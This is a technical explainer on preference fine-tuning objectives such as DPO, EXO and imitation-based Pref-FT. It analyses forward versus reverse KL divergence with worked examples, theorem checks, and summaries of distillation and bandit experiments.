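The steps are equal only on average, and a single pair gives a much noisier estimate of the direction under Pref-FT than under DPO. In the example, 81% of pairs contain A twice. Pref-FT raises A on each of these pairs, and the other pairs must offset this. DPO's two terms cancel on such a pair, so it makes no change. With the steps scaled to the same average, the total variance of the update to the three scores is 0.25 per pair for Pref-FT and 0.09 for DPO. If responses almost never repeat, the ratio of the variances is closer to two. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture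 that the benefit of a negative gradient could be formalised as a lower-variance learning signal, and the calculation supports this in this simple case. Lower variance can speed up training without making it mode-seeking.

The identity depends on where the pairs come from. In the UltraFeedback experiment, other models wrote the responses, so g_w + g_l does not average to zero. Pref-FT then has a component that DPO lacks, which pulls the model towards the style of those other models regardless of which response won. Leaving out pairs that annotators judge equal also breaks the identity. If the developer removes all pairs of identical responses from the example, the two directions remain almost parallel, but the steps no longer differ by a factor of exactly β.

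### Where they part

After the first update, an offline dataset no longer comes from the current policy. The average of ½(g_w + g_l) over pairs from π_ref is then the gradient of E[log π(y|x)] with y drawn from π_ref, which is −∇KL(π_ref || π). Pref-FT's expected step is therefore

½ E[g_w − g_l] − ∇KL(π_ref || π)

Imitating the chosen responses is the same as following half the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, plus a penalty that pulls the model back toward the reference policy. The penalty has no effect at the start and grows as the model moves away. With free scores, the contrast stays constant, and the model stops at the filtered distribution, where the penalty cancels it, which is why filtered learning has a ceiling.

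DPO has no such pull and stops when the preference probabilities implied by the policy match the labels. With unconstrained scores, enough pairs and Bradley-Terry labels, this happens at π*. In the example, Pref-FT stops once the odds of B against A have grown 1.5-fold, while DPO with β = 0.2 continues until they have grown 148-fold. At the point where Pref-FT stops, DPO's average push on a pair of A and B is still 91% of its initial strength.

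Two runs with the same labels and the same initial direction can thus end with A at 0.86 in one and 0.057 in the other. The gap comes from how far each method goes before it stops, since both end points keep B at four times C. A developer may mistakenly attribute it to mode-seeking.

If a good response always beats a poor one in the labels, DPO has no finite end point, because the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero. The same happens for a pair labeled only once, unless what the model learns from other pairs prevents it.

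### The argument that DPO is a forward KL

Ji and colleagues first generalise DPO from two responses to K. For each prompt, they draw K responses from the reference policy and define two distributions over them. One comes from the reward model, with each response's share proportional to exp(r/β_r). The other comes from the policy, with shares proportional to (π/π_ref)^β_π. Call these p_r and p_f. The loss is the cross-entropy

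−Σ p_r(i) log p_f(i)

With two responses and a label that puts all its weight on the chosen one, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Ji and colleagues then let K go to infinity. Take β_π = 1 and β_r = β. Because the responses come from π_ref, the sum of π/π_ref over them approaches K, and the sum of exp(r/β) approaches K times the normaliser Z. It follows that p_f(i) approaches π/(K π_ref) and p_r(i) approaches π*/(K π_ref). Averaging over responses from π_ref cancels the π_ref in p_r and leaves

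−Σ π*(y|x) log π(y|x)

plus a constant. Up to another constant, this is the forward KL from π* to π, so the loss has the same gradient as that KL. They call this Theorem 3.3.

A forward-KL loss can contain a negative gradient, so a negative gradient does not show that an objective is a reverse KL. An update on the K responses multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by β_π(p_r(i) − p_f(i)), which is negative when the policy gives the response a larger share than its reward warrants. The update then explicitly pushes that response down, as DPO does, even though the loss minimises a forward KL in the limit.

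The theorem does not fully apply to ordinary DPO either. It requires an unlimited number of responses per prompt with graded rewards, whereas DPO has two responses and a label. Ordinary DPO also corresponds to different values for the two temperatures, β_π = β and β_r = 1, for which the theorem gives a forward KL between softened versions of π* and π that are both closer to the reference. The optimum is still π*, but the objective penalizes a given deviation from it by a different amount.

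Ordinary DPO minimises exactly a forward KL over labels. For each pair, the true preference gives one response a probability p of winning, and the policy implies a probability σ(h) for the same response. The expected loss is the KL between these two-outcome distributions, with the true one first, plus the entropy of the label. This holds for any number of pairs because DPO is maximum likelihood on the labels. The forward KL over whole responses appears only in the limit.

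### EXO, a loss with the KL reversed

If DPO minimises a forward KL, swapping the two distributions gives a reverse KL. Ji and colleagues do this in efficient exact optimization (EXO), which uses the same K responses and the same two distributions but minimises KL(p_f || p_r). They prove that, as K goes to infinity, EXO's gradient matches the gradient of the reverse KL to π*, and therefore matches the gradient of the penalised reward up to a constant factor. Comparing EXO with DPO tests the effect of the KL's direction while keeping a negative gradient in both methods. Tajwar and colleagues' comparison of DPO with Pref-FT does not do this.

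For preference pairs, Ji and colleagues replace the hard label with probabilities of 1 − ε and ε, where ε is 0.001, because the reverse KL to a hard label would be infinite. Differentiating this loss shows that EXO moves along g_w − g_l, exactly as DPO does. With two responses, all that remains of the KL's direction is the weight that each pair receives:

| Implied reward gap h | DPO weight | EXO weight |
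|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly wrong) | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0 |

Both weights are also multiplied by β_π. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. EXO gives those pairs almost no weight, because its weight includes the product of the policy's shares for the two responses, which is tiny when one share is close to zero. This reflects how little the reverse KL penalizes missing modes. On pairs that the model ranks correctly, EXO keeps pushing for longer, until h reaches 6.9.

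At the start, all pairs have h = 0, and EXO's step is about 3.5 times as large as DPO's, in the same direction. Both methods used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels a constant factor like this but not the differences that develop later.

The pairwise version of EXO also has a different end point from DPO. If B beats A 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry labels with a reward gap of 1 imply, DPO settles at h = 1 and EXO at h = (2 × 0.73 − 1) × 6.9, or about 3.2. With β = 0.2, EXO then gives A a probability of about one in a million, compared with 0.057 under π*. So when labels are noisy, DPO recovers π* from pairs, while EXO overshoots despite being nominally exact. Ji and colleagues' exactness theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes many responses and a reward model.

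### The experiments with EXO

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B models on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. They compared both losses on preference pairs and on sets of four responses per prompt that a reward model had scored. GPT-4 judged each model's text against the chosen response in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| Method | Training signal | Summaries | Dialogue |
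|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO | pairs | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO, K = 4 | reward model | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| EXO, K = 4 | reward model | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| PPO | reward model | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The comparison on pairs changes both the direction of the KL and, as described above, the end point. With four scored responses, both losses have the same target p_r, so this comparison isolates the direction better. EXO leads by 23 points on summaries and 11 on dialogue. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per model, which gives each figure a standard error of around five points, so the lead is clear on summaries but less so on dialogue. Scoring 512 prompts with the reward model gives the same order but a dialogue lead of 6 points.

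PPO complicates this explanation because it optimises the penalised reward, and so minimises a reverse KL to an optimal policy, but on dialogue it did about as well as DPO with K = 4. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue to the starting model's 66.5% of the time, and DPO's 75.5% of the time. Ji and colleagues attribute PPO's weakness to the high variance of its updates. If so, how a method estimates its gradient can matter as much as the direction of the KL.

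Settings that leave the theoretical optimum unchanged also affect the results. On dialogue, Ji and colleagues tried four ways of splitting the same β between β_π and β_r in EXO, and the win rate against the chosen responses ranged from 52.0% to 60.0%. That 8-point spread is not much smaller than EXO's 11-point lead over DPO.

In a smaller experiment that tests the link to the forward KL more directly, Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At a given distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward with four scored responses than with pairs, but did worse with eight than with four. The decline fits their account, since the theorem says that DPO gets closer to a forward KL as the number of responses, K, grows. They also used 256 sampled continuations to estimate how far each policy had moved from the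 starting model on individual prompts. The DPO policy gave too much probability to continuations that were unlikely under the starting model, while the EXO policy matched the optimum better where most of the probability lay.

Their explanation is that a language model, which writes one token at a time, cannot represent every π*. They cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues and report that both losses converged within the single epoch of training. This is the textbook argument about where training converges, whereas Tajwar and colleagues' claim is about how the model changes on the way there. If EXO beat DPO, that would support the textbook account of mode-seeking and count against Tajwar and colleagues' classification of DPO.

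### The KL in the penalty

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the KL that a method uses as a penalty with the KL that its loss minimises. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues showed that DPO can use a penalty other than KL(π || π_ref) and still train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, f-DPO, allows forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of mismatch) and other divergences. They report that these penalties balance performance against the variety of outputs.

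With the forward penalty KL(π_ref || π), for instance, the optimum satisfies

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The implied reward is then −β π_ref/π plus a constant, and this replaces β log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss. In the example with β = 0.2, the optimum moves from (0.057, 0.754, 0.189) to (0.176, 0.659, 0.165). The forward penalty protects A, which was common under the reference policy, even though A is poor. It does nothing to even out B and C.

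DPO's loss is still maximum likelihood on labels, and hence a forward KL over them, whichever penalty the developer picks. EXO keeps the penalty and instead changes the direction of the KL in the loss. The claim that DPO "uses a reverse KL" is therefore accurate only for its penalty.

Evidence about which direction of the KL penalty works better does not show which divergence to π* a loss should minimise, or vice versa. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions in reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The reverse penalty worked better. The paper attributes this to the forward penalty keeping outputs more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

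### Later work on the direction of the loss

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 accept the forward-KL reading of DPO or build on it, but they disagree about whether it is a defect. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) treats it as a defect, describing DPO as mean-seeking and replacing the forward KL with a reverse KL for image-generating models. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the DPO model spread over the target, while the model trained with the new method concentrated on the dominant mode.

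*ADPO* (2025), by contrast, compares groups of responses with a forward KL, arguing that a reverse KL is brittle when labels are noisy. Pairwise EXO's overshoot in the example is one instance of this problem. Ji and colleagues themselves note that an accurate reward model matters more for mode-seeking methods, because these methods concentrate probability on whatever the reward model ranks highest.

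*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also moves towards a forward KL, in reinforcement learning. It attributes early collapse onto one kind of solution to the reverse KL behind policy-gradient methods, and instead uses a forward KL to match the distribution within groups of responses. *APO* (Wang, 2025) starts near the forward KL and moves towards the reverse KL only while the policy is improving and its confidence is well calibrated.

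*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that forward KL, reverse KL and a squared log-ratio loss all have the same optimum. It swaps the usual labels, using "forward" for the loss that averages over the policy's own samples.

### What happens along the path

The first gradient step cannot show whether DPO moves probability the way gradient descent on a reverse KL would. When the reward takes only two values and each response's score can be adjusted independently, the expected first steps of Pref-FT, DPO, the forward KL and the reverse KL are all parallel. In the example, each step takes from A and divides the gain between B and C four to one.

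Later steps differ because the reverse KL scales each response's update by its current probability under the model, so a response that has gained probability gets a larger update. In offline DPO with free scores, the size of the update depends instead on how often the response appears in the dataset. Pairs of A and B make up 14% of the example's data throughout training. If the policy reached (0.45, 0.44, 0.11), they would make up 40% of freshly sampled pairs, but an offline method doesn't train on fresh samples.

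Sampling fresh pairs from the current policy restores the missing scaling. Suppose reward gaps are small enough for σ to be nearly a straight line. Averaging the DPO update over such pairs, with Bradley-Terry labels, then gives

−(β²/2) ∇KL(π || π*)

For any network, this is a gradient descent step on the reverse KL to the optimal policy. The linear approximation is good for gaps of up to about 1, where it gives a preference probability of 0.75 and the true value is 0.73. The loss, including how it pushes down bad responses, is the same as in offline DPO, so the reverse-KL step results from the source of the pairs.

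## Does a reverse KL move probability faster than a forward KL?

Penalised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL to the optimal policy, while imitation minimises a forward KL to a filtered distribution. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods partly to how each divergence moves probability during training. They isolate this effect in the model with a free score, or logit, for every response, where only the path of training can differ. They run gradient descent with the same fixed target and learning rate for both divergences.

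### The two updates

Write p for the model's distribution, q for the target and f_j for the logit of response j. The forward KL depends on the model only through −Σ q_i log p_i. Raising f_j changes log p_j at a rate of 1 − p_j and every other log-probability at a rate of −p_j. Since q sums to one, the derivative of the forward KL is p_j − q_j. Gradient descent moves against the derivative:

forward KL: change in f_j = η (q_j − p_j)

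For the reverse KL, each term p_i log(p_i/q_i) has derivative log(p_i/q_i) + 1 with respect to p_i. Combining this with the derivative of the softmax cancels the 1 and leaves

reverse KL: change in f_j = η p_j [log(q_j/p_j) + KL(p || q)]

Lemma 6.4 of Tajwar and colleagues gives the forward and reverse KL updates. The forward update depends only on the gap between a response's current probability and its target, so a response that should rise from 0.01 to 0.50 gets a push of 0.49.

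The reverse update differs in two ways. First, it scales the change in each logit by p_j, so a rare response gets a small push even if the target gives it a much higher probability. Second, it compares each response's log(p/q) with KL(p || q), which is the average of log(p/q) over the model's own responses. A logit falls only if its response's log(p/q) is above that average.

### The three cases of Theorem 6.5

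The theorem compares two responses, 1 and 2, after one update from the same starting point. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of response 1 against response 2, written Δ_f for the forward KL and Δ_r for the reverse KL. The normalising constants cancel, so Δ is the change in response 1's logit minus the change in response 2's logit.

| Case | Current policy | Target | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ = p₂, between δ₁ and 1 − δ₂ | q₁ ≥ q₂ + β | Δ_r > Δ_f |
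| 2 | p₂ + β ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂ | q₁ = q₂ > c₀ p₁, with c₀ > 1 | Δ_r > Δ_f |
| 3 | p₂ + β ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂ | q₁ = q₂ < c₁ p₂, with c₁ < 1 | Δ_r < Δ_f |

Here β is a minimum gap between two probabilities and is unrelated to the penalty in the reward objective. The theorem holds "for appropriate positive constants", and its implications depend a good deal on what those constants have to be.

### Case 1 and its threshold

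In case 1 the policy gives two responses the same probability p, and the target prefers one of them. Tajwar and colleagues summarise the result as the reverse KL modifying probability "more aggressively". The updates give

Δ_f = η (q₁ − q₂) and Δ_r = η p log(q₁/q₂)

so the reverse KL separates the two responses faster only if

p > (q₁ − q₂) / log(q₁/q₂)

The right-hand side is the logarithmic mean of q₁ and q₂, which lies between them and never exceeds their ordinary average. The proof in the appendix derives the same condition from the mean-value theorem and sets δ₁ equal to this threshold. The lower bound on p in the paper's theorem therefore excludes more than just probabilities near zero.

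With q₁ = 0.5 and q₂ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.25:

| Current probability of each response | Forward KL, Δ_f/η | Reverse KL, Δ_r/η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

At p = 0.3 the reverse KL separates the two responses faster, but at p = 0.01 the forward KL separates them 25 times as fast as the reverse KL does. The forward KL is always faster if both responses have probabilities below the smaller of their two targets. The reverse KL is always faster if p is above the average of the two targets, which means the pair already has too much total probability.

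The threshold is lower when the target nearly rules out one of the responses. If q₂ were one in a million instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.04. This is consistent with the logarithm in the reverse update, which grows without limit as the target probability approaches zero. The reverse KL quickly moves probability from a response that the target nearly rules out to a good one, provided that the model already gives both a noticeable probability.

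Preference fine-tuning starts at p = π_ref, and the target π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where β is now the penalty. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a β of 0.2, exp(r/β) is 148 and 55. Leaving out the learning rate, Δ_r is then p and Δ_f is 94p/Z, so the reverse KL separates the two faster only if Z is above 94. If all other responses have a reward of 0 or 1, this requires the reference policy to already give a response with a reward of 1 about 63% of the time. In the running example, it gives a good answer 10% of the time, so Z is 15.7 and the forward KL separates such a pair six times as fast.

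Tajwar and colleagues report that negative gradients and on-policy sampling help most when high-reward responses are rare under the reference policy, and that plain imitation can be enough when such responses are common. Case 1 gives the reverse KL its advantage in roughly the opposite situation, so this part of the theorem can't explain their experimental finding, though the finding may still be right.

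### Cases 2 and 3

In cases 2 and 3 the target treats the two responses alike, but the policy gives response 1 more probability. A single formula covers both cases:

Δ_r − Δ_f = η (p₁ − p₂) [KL(p || q) − log(c/q)]

where q is the shared target and c is a number between p₂ and p₁. If both responses are below their target, log(c/q) is negative and the bracket is positive. The inequality in case 2 therefore holds whenever q is at least p₁, without any need for the constant c₀. This is the best-founded part of the theorem. The forward update raises the rarer response more, because it has further to go, while the reverse update gives relatively more to the likelier one.

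According to the paper's heading for case 2, the reverse KL increases probability "only on a subset" of equally good responses. This is a stronger claim than the inequality, which only compares two rates of change. The inequality does not imply that the rarer response's probability stays the same, and usually it rises too.

Case 3 is the claim that when two responses both have too much probability, the reverse KL cuts the likelier one harder relative to the other. By the formula, this requires log(c/q) to exceed KL(p || q), so the pair must be further above target than the policy's average. A policy that puts far too much probability on one response can break this condition. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and targets of 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.91. The responses at 0.20 and 0.10 should both shrink, but neither is further above target than the average,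 because the response at 0.65 is so far above its own target.

| Current probability | Target | Forward change in logit | Reverse change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 | +0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | +0.86 | +0.29 |

With a learning rate of 1, one forward update raises the log-odds of the good response against the one at 0.20 by 1.02, while one reverse update raises them by 0.02. The reverse KL efficiently removes probability from the worst response here, but moves it to mediocre responses almost as readily as to the good one. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some sufficiently small c₁ works. A target at 40% of the smaller current probability is not small enough in this example.

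### Selectivity and speed

Under the running example's original rewards, the first forward and reverse KL updates point the same way, and the reverse update is about half as long. To show case 2, we therefore change the rewards of A, B and C to 0, 1.12 and 1.40. With β = 0.2, the optimum is about (0.02, 0.49, 0.49). The reference policy is still (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), so the best response, C, is also the rarest.

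| First change in logit, with η = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.88 | +0.41 | +0.47 |
| Reverse KL | −0.53 | +0.40 | +0.13 |

The reverse update is more selective, since it raises B three times as much as C, while the forward update raises C slightly more than B. The reverse update is also slower. It lowers A's logit by 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the forward update, although A is 45 times as likely as it should be. This is because the reverse update subtracts the average of log(p/q) under the policy, which is KL(p || q), from each response's own log(p/q). A accounts for 90% of the policy's responses, so the average of 3.2 is close to A's own value of 3.8, and the small difference between them limits how far A's logit falls.

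When the learning rate is small enough for changes in probability to be proportional to it, A's probability falls by 0.117 per unit of learning rate under the forward KL and by 0.079 under the reverse KL. Even B, which the reverse update singles out, gains less probability under the reverse KL (0.068) than under the forward KL (0.093). Case 2 still holds because it concerns how B and C compare with each other, not how quickly either catches up with A.

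The paper's claim is about the first few updates, so a single update is not enough to test it. The next table shows both divergences over ten updates with a learning rate of 1. The numbers come from applying the two formulas repeatedly, and no paper reports them.

| Updates | Forward KL: A, B, C | Reverse KL: A, B, C | Average reward, forward | Average reward, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.23, 0.06 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
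| 2 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.48, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.77, 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.19, 0.48, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.82, 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.09, 0.46, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.65, 0.27 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

By the third update, the reverse KL behaves as Tajwar and colleagues describe. It has lowered A's probability to 0.17, about half the forward KL's figure, and moved nearly all of the freed probability to B. The factor p_j makes B's updates grow as B becomes more likely, which raises its probability even faster. B overshoots its target of 0.49 and reaches 0.82, while C, which has the highest reward, has only 0.08 after five updates.

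After ten updates the reverse KL has lost its lead, and the forward KL has the higher average reward because it has been raising C all along. The reverse KL is by then moving probability from B to C and would end at the same target. A developer gets a better model from the reverse KL when stopping after three updates, but from the forward KL when stopping after one or ten. Halving the learning rate spreads the path over more updates but barely changes its shape.

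Comparing speed at a single learning rate is also a weak test because developers normally tune the learning rate for each method. A higher rate would make up for the reverse KL's short first step, but it would not make the step less selective, because the ratio between B's and C's updates stays the same. Selectivity is therefore a more robust property than speed, although it can work against the best response.

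### When good responses are rare

The reverse KL caught up in only two updates because B started at 0.08. Suppose the reference policy instead gives A 0.999, B 0.0008 and C 0.0002, with the same target as before. The first forward update raises B's logit by 0.49, while the first reverse update raises it by 0.008, about 1/59 as much. After five updates at a learning rate of 1, A is down to 0.53 with the forward KL but still above 0.998 with the reverse KL. B's growth under the reverse KL becomes noticeable only after dozens more updates.

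These figures assume exact gradients. An algorithm that estimates the reverse KL from the model's own responses also has to sample a good one first, and a batch of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time. A learning rate 59 times as high would equalise the first step, but it would make later updates very large once B became common.

Offline DPO avoids this delay because the size of its update scales with how often a response appears in the dataset. If the good response to a prompt comes from a stronger model, DPO can raise its probability at full strength while the model being trained still rarely produces it. If DPO helps in such a setting, that is evidence about negative gradients or the data, but not about the reverse KL, whose update would be weak there.

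### Close to the target

The formulas also show why the two gradients agree to first order near the target. If q_j = p_j(1 + ε_j) with ε_j small, the forward update is η p_j ε_j. In the reverse update, log(q_j/p_j) is about ε_j and KL(p || q) is of order ε², so the update is also about η p_j ε_j. For example, at (0.021, 0.494, 0.485), the forward changes are −0.0010, −0.0040 and +0.0050, and the reverse changes are the same to four decimal places.

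Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, rely on this agreement when they train a small component to decide which parts of a language model's stored context to discard, so that the reduced model's predictions match the full model's. They note that the forward and reverse KL gradients agree to first order but differ in how they treat tokens that the full model considers improbable. They chose the reverse KL by experiment.

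This applies only when the probabilities are close in relative terms. A response with probability 0.001 and a target of 0.01 is only 0.009 away, but its target is ten times its current probability. The forward push on it is 0.009, while the reverse push is at most about 0.002 when the KL is close to zero. So late in training, the two directions can agree on common responses but still differ on rare ones.

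### Swapping the direction in distillation

Distillation allows a fairly direct test of the theory, because the teacher's next-token probabilities provide the whole target q at every position, and researchers can switch the direction of the KL without changing anything else. Three studies from 2026 do this.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and the correct response, while the student receives only the question. At each token of the correct response, training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's, and the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. The method normally uses the forward KL. To compare it with the reverse KL, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for four passes over the data in each direction. The two tasks were answering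 questions about news from after the model's training cutoff and writing correct calls to software tools.

| Accuracy (%) | News | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.50 | 34.02 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 36.75 | 60.83 |
| Self-distillation, forward KL | 38.00 | 66.30 |
| Self-distillation, reverse KL | 11.00 | 55.67 |

The gap is largest where the model initially gave the right token very little probability, as the factor p_j predicts. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and one wrong token the rest, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The forward update on the right token is 0.90 and the reverse update is 0.009. The AdamW optimiser rescales the overall size of the updates, but it cannot fully restore the balance between a new fact and tokens the model has already partly learned.

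The news result is unlikely to be due to chance. The test has 400 questions, so the 27-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so its 10.6-point gap is about ten questions, or roughly one and a half standard errors. Zhu and colleagues did not report repeat runs with the reverse KL. Five runs with the forward KL on tool use varied by less than a point, which suggests that the random seed matters little, but repeat runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few questions.

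In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a broader comparison. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They independently varied the direction of the KL, whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, and whether the learning rate was low or high. Every run had 150 updates and three seeds, so the results show how much progress each loss makes in that many updates.

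Average accuracy with the forward KL was between 71% and 73% in every combination, while with the reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. At its best setting, the reverse KL only matched the forward KL, and its accuracy depended much more on the learning rate and on who wrote the text. It did better on text the student had written. This again fits the formula, since the student is more likely to give reasonable probability to the right next token in its own text, but Piskorz and colleagues' comparison does not isolate that mechanism.

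The same study shows that raising the learning rate to speed up a slow loss hurts performance on unrelated tasks. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points when the rate was five times higher.

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, used distillation to make models forget certain facts about fictional authors. A frozen teacher is instructed not to reveal those facts, and the student learns to behave the same way without the instruction. The student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies a distribution at each token. The researchers call a teacher good if it keeps steering the student away from the forbidden answer throughout the response, and bad if it does so only for the first few tokens. The table gives the word overlap between the trained model's answers and the answers it was meant to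 forget, where lower is better. Before training, the overlap was 0.985 for Llama2-7B and 0.933 for Qwen3-8B.

| Teacher | Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Llama2-7B | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Good | Qwen3-8B | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Bad | Llama2-7B | 0.039 | 0.736 |
| Bad | Qwen3-8B | 0.003 | 0.554 |

With a good teacher, the direction of the KL made almost no difference to the overlap. With a bad one, the forward KL still suppressed the answers, while the reverse KL left more than half of the overlap in place. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the forward gradient, which lets the student learn more from a signal that appears at only a few positions. Successful forgetting requires more than low overlap, however. With the bad teacher, both models trained with the forward KL resembled a model that had never seen the facts less closely than they did with the good teacher,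 and they scored lower on a combined measure of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

However, the reverse KL did slightly better in the mathematics distillation experiments by Zhao, Xin and colleagues. Together, the four studies suggest that the reverse KL can match or slightly beat the forward KL when the student already gives the right tokens some probability, but can do much worse when the student does not.

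### From a known target to preference data

Distillation tests the updates in Lemma 6.4 more directly than any preference experiment could, because the forward and reverse KL have the same known target. Preference training has only labeled pairs of responses, and each method derives a different target from them. The forward KL's quick start in the examples above depends on a training signal that contains B and C at their target rates of 49% each, which imitating preferred responses from the reference policy does not provide.

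In the example with rewards of 0, 1.12 and 1.40, suppose the better response always wins. Pref-FT's target is then (0.81, 0.15, 0.04), and its first changes to the logits of A, B and C are −0.09, +0.07 and +0.02. Reinforcement learning, which minimizes the reverse KL to the optimal policy, gives −0.53, +0.40 and +0.13 at the same learning rate. It would start about six times as fast as Pref-FT, although a forward KL to the same optimum would start faster than either. When the good responses have probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, reinforcement learning's first change to B's logit is about ten times Pref-FT's. The difference in speed between reinforcement learning and Pref-FT comes from their targets, and Theorem 6.5 cannot show it because the theorem uses the same target q for both divergences.

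The distillation studies also compare distributions over the next token, while the reverse KL in reinforcement learning compares distributions over whole responses. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the two are not interchangeable, even when the student writes the text. Distillation treats each sampled text as fixed when it computes the update, so it ignores how the student's earlier tokens affect the text that follows. The gradient of a reverse KL at every token is therefore not generally the gradient of the reverse KL over responses.

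DPO is even further from this case, because its loss is not a reverse KL to the optimal policy and its offline updates lack the factor p_j. The distillation results are evidence against the general claim that reverse KL losses learn faster. They don't show whether pushing down rejected responses helps, because the forward KL update also lowers the probability of every response that is above its target.

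## What did the bandit, length and preference-data experiments find?

Tajwar and colleagues tested their claim in a small artificial problem with a known reward, on language models trained to control the length of their answers, and on models trained with general preference data. In all three, methods that push down bad responses usually earned more reward than offline imitation. In the artificial problem and the length tasks, the gap was largest when the reference policy rarely produced good responses. Mode-seeking is only one possible reason for these results.

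### The bandit problem

A bandit is a decision problem with one choice and an immediate reward, much like a model that writes one response and receives one score. In this one, the prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response is a sequence of ten tokens from the same vocabulary. The policy is a small transformer with 0.9 million parameters. Each token a, numbered from 0 to 99, has its own reward, and a response earns the average of its ten token rewards. There are two reward functions:

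R₁(a) = exp(−((a − 70)/10)²)

R₂(a) = exp(−((a − 20)/10)²)

A token at the peak earns 1, and a token ten places away earns 0.37.

Tajwar and colleagues built the reference policy from 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred at −0.7 with a scale of 0.4. They clipped the draws to between −1 and 1 and sorted them into 100 bins of equal width, one for each token. The curve peaks near token 15, and token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70. The reference policy therefore often produces the tokens that R₂ rewards and rarely produces those that R₁ rewards.

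In the offline experiments, the reference policy generated ten responses per prompt. Best-of-N imitated the best of them. RWR imitated all ten, but with standardised rewards and β = 0.1, it gave a response 22,000 times the weight of one whose reward was one standard deviation lower. IPO trained on pairs, with the higher-reward response as the chosen one. The fourth method, the best-of-N variant with a push-down, imitated the best response and pushed down each of the other nine, usually with the same weight as the term for the best one. The researchers tried ten learning rates per experiment and ran five random seeds.

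IPO and best-of-N with the push-down both learned better policies than plain best-of-N and RWR. Under R₁, IPO also earned more reward at a given KL from the reference policy, so its advantage did not come only from moving further from that policy. Under R₂, the gap between IPO and RWR, the better of the two imitation methods, was smaller. Adding the push-down improved best-of-N substantially under both rewards and brought it close to IPO. This is the paper's cleanest comparison, because both versions of best-of-N start from the same ten responses and differ only in the added term.

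The one exception was that best-of-N beat IPO under R₂ when the researchers shortened the responses to a single token. They suggest that maximum likelihood does well enough when there are so few possible responses.

### How much reward could imitation earn?

A model that exactly reproduces the best-of-N training data, even by memorising it, has the same average reward as the selected responses. The following estimates of that average come from the published definitions, and no paper reports them. Cauchy draws outside the interval can be moved to the nearest edge or dropped, and each range covers both treatments.

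| Reward | Reference policy | Best of 10, ten-token responses | Best of 10, one-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (rare peak) | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.3–0.4 |
| R₂ (common peak) | 0.25–0.39 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.87–0.94 |

Selection works poorly on ten-token responses because each response's reward is an average over its tokens. A response with one excellent token usually has nine ordinary ones, so the best of ten responses is only slightly better than the rest. With a single token, the best of ten under R₂ is usually close to the peak, so IPO can do only slightly better. The ceiling on filtered data therefore explains both the general pattern and the one-token exception.

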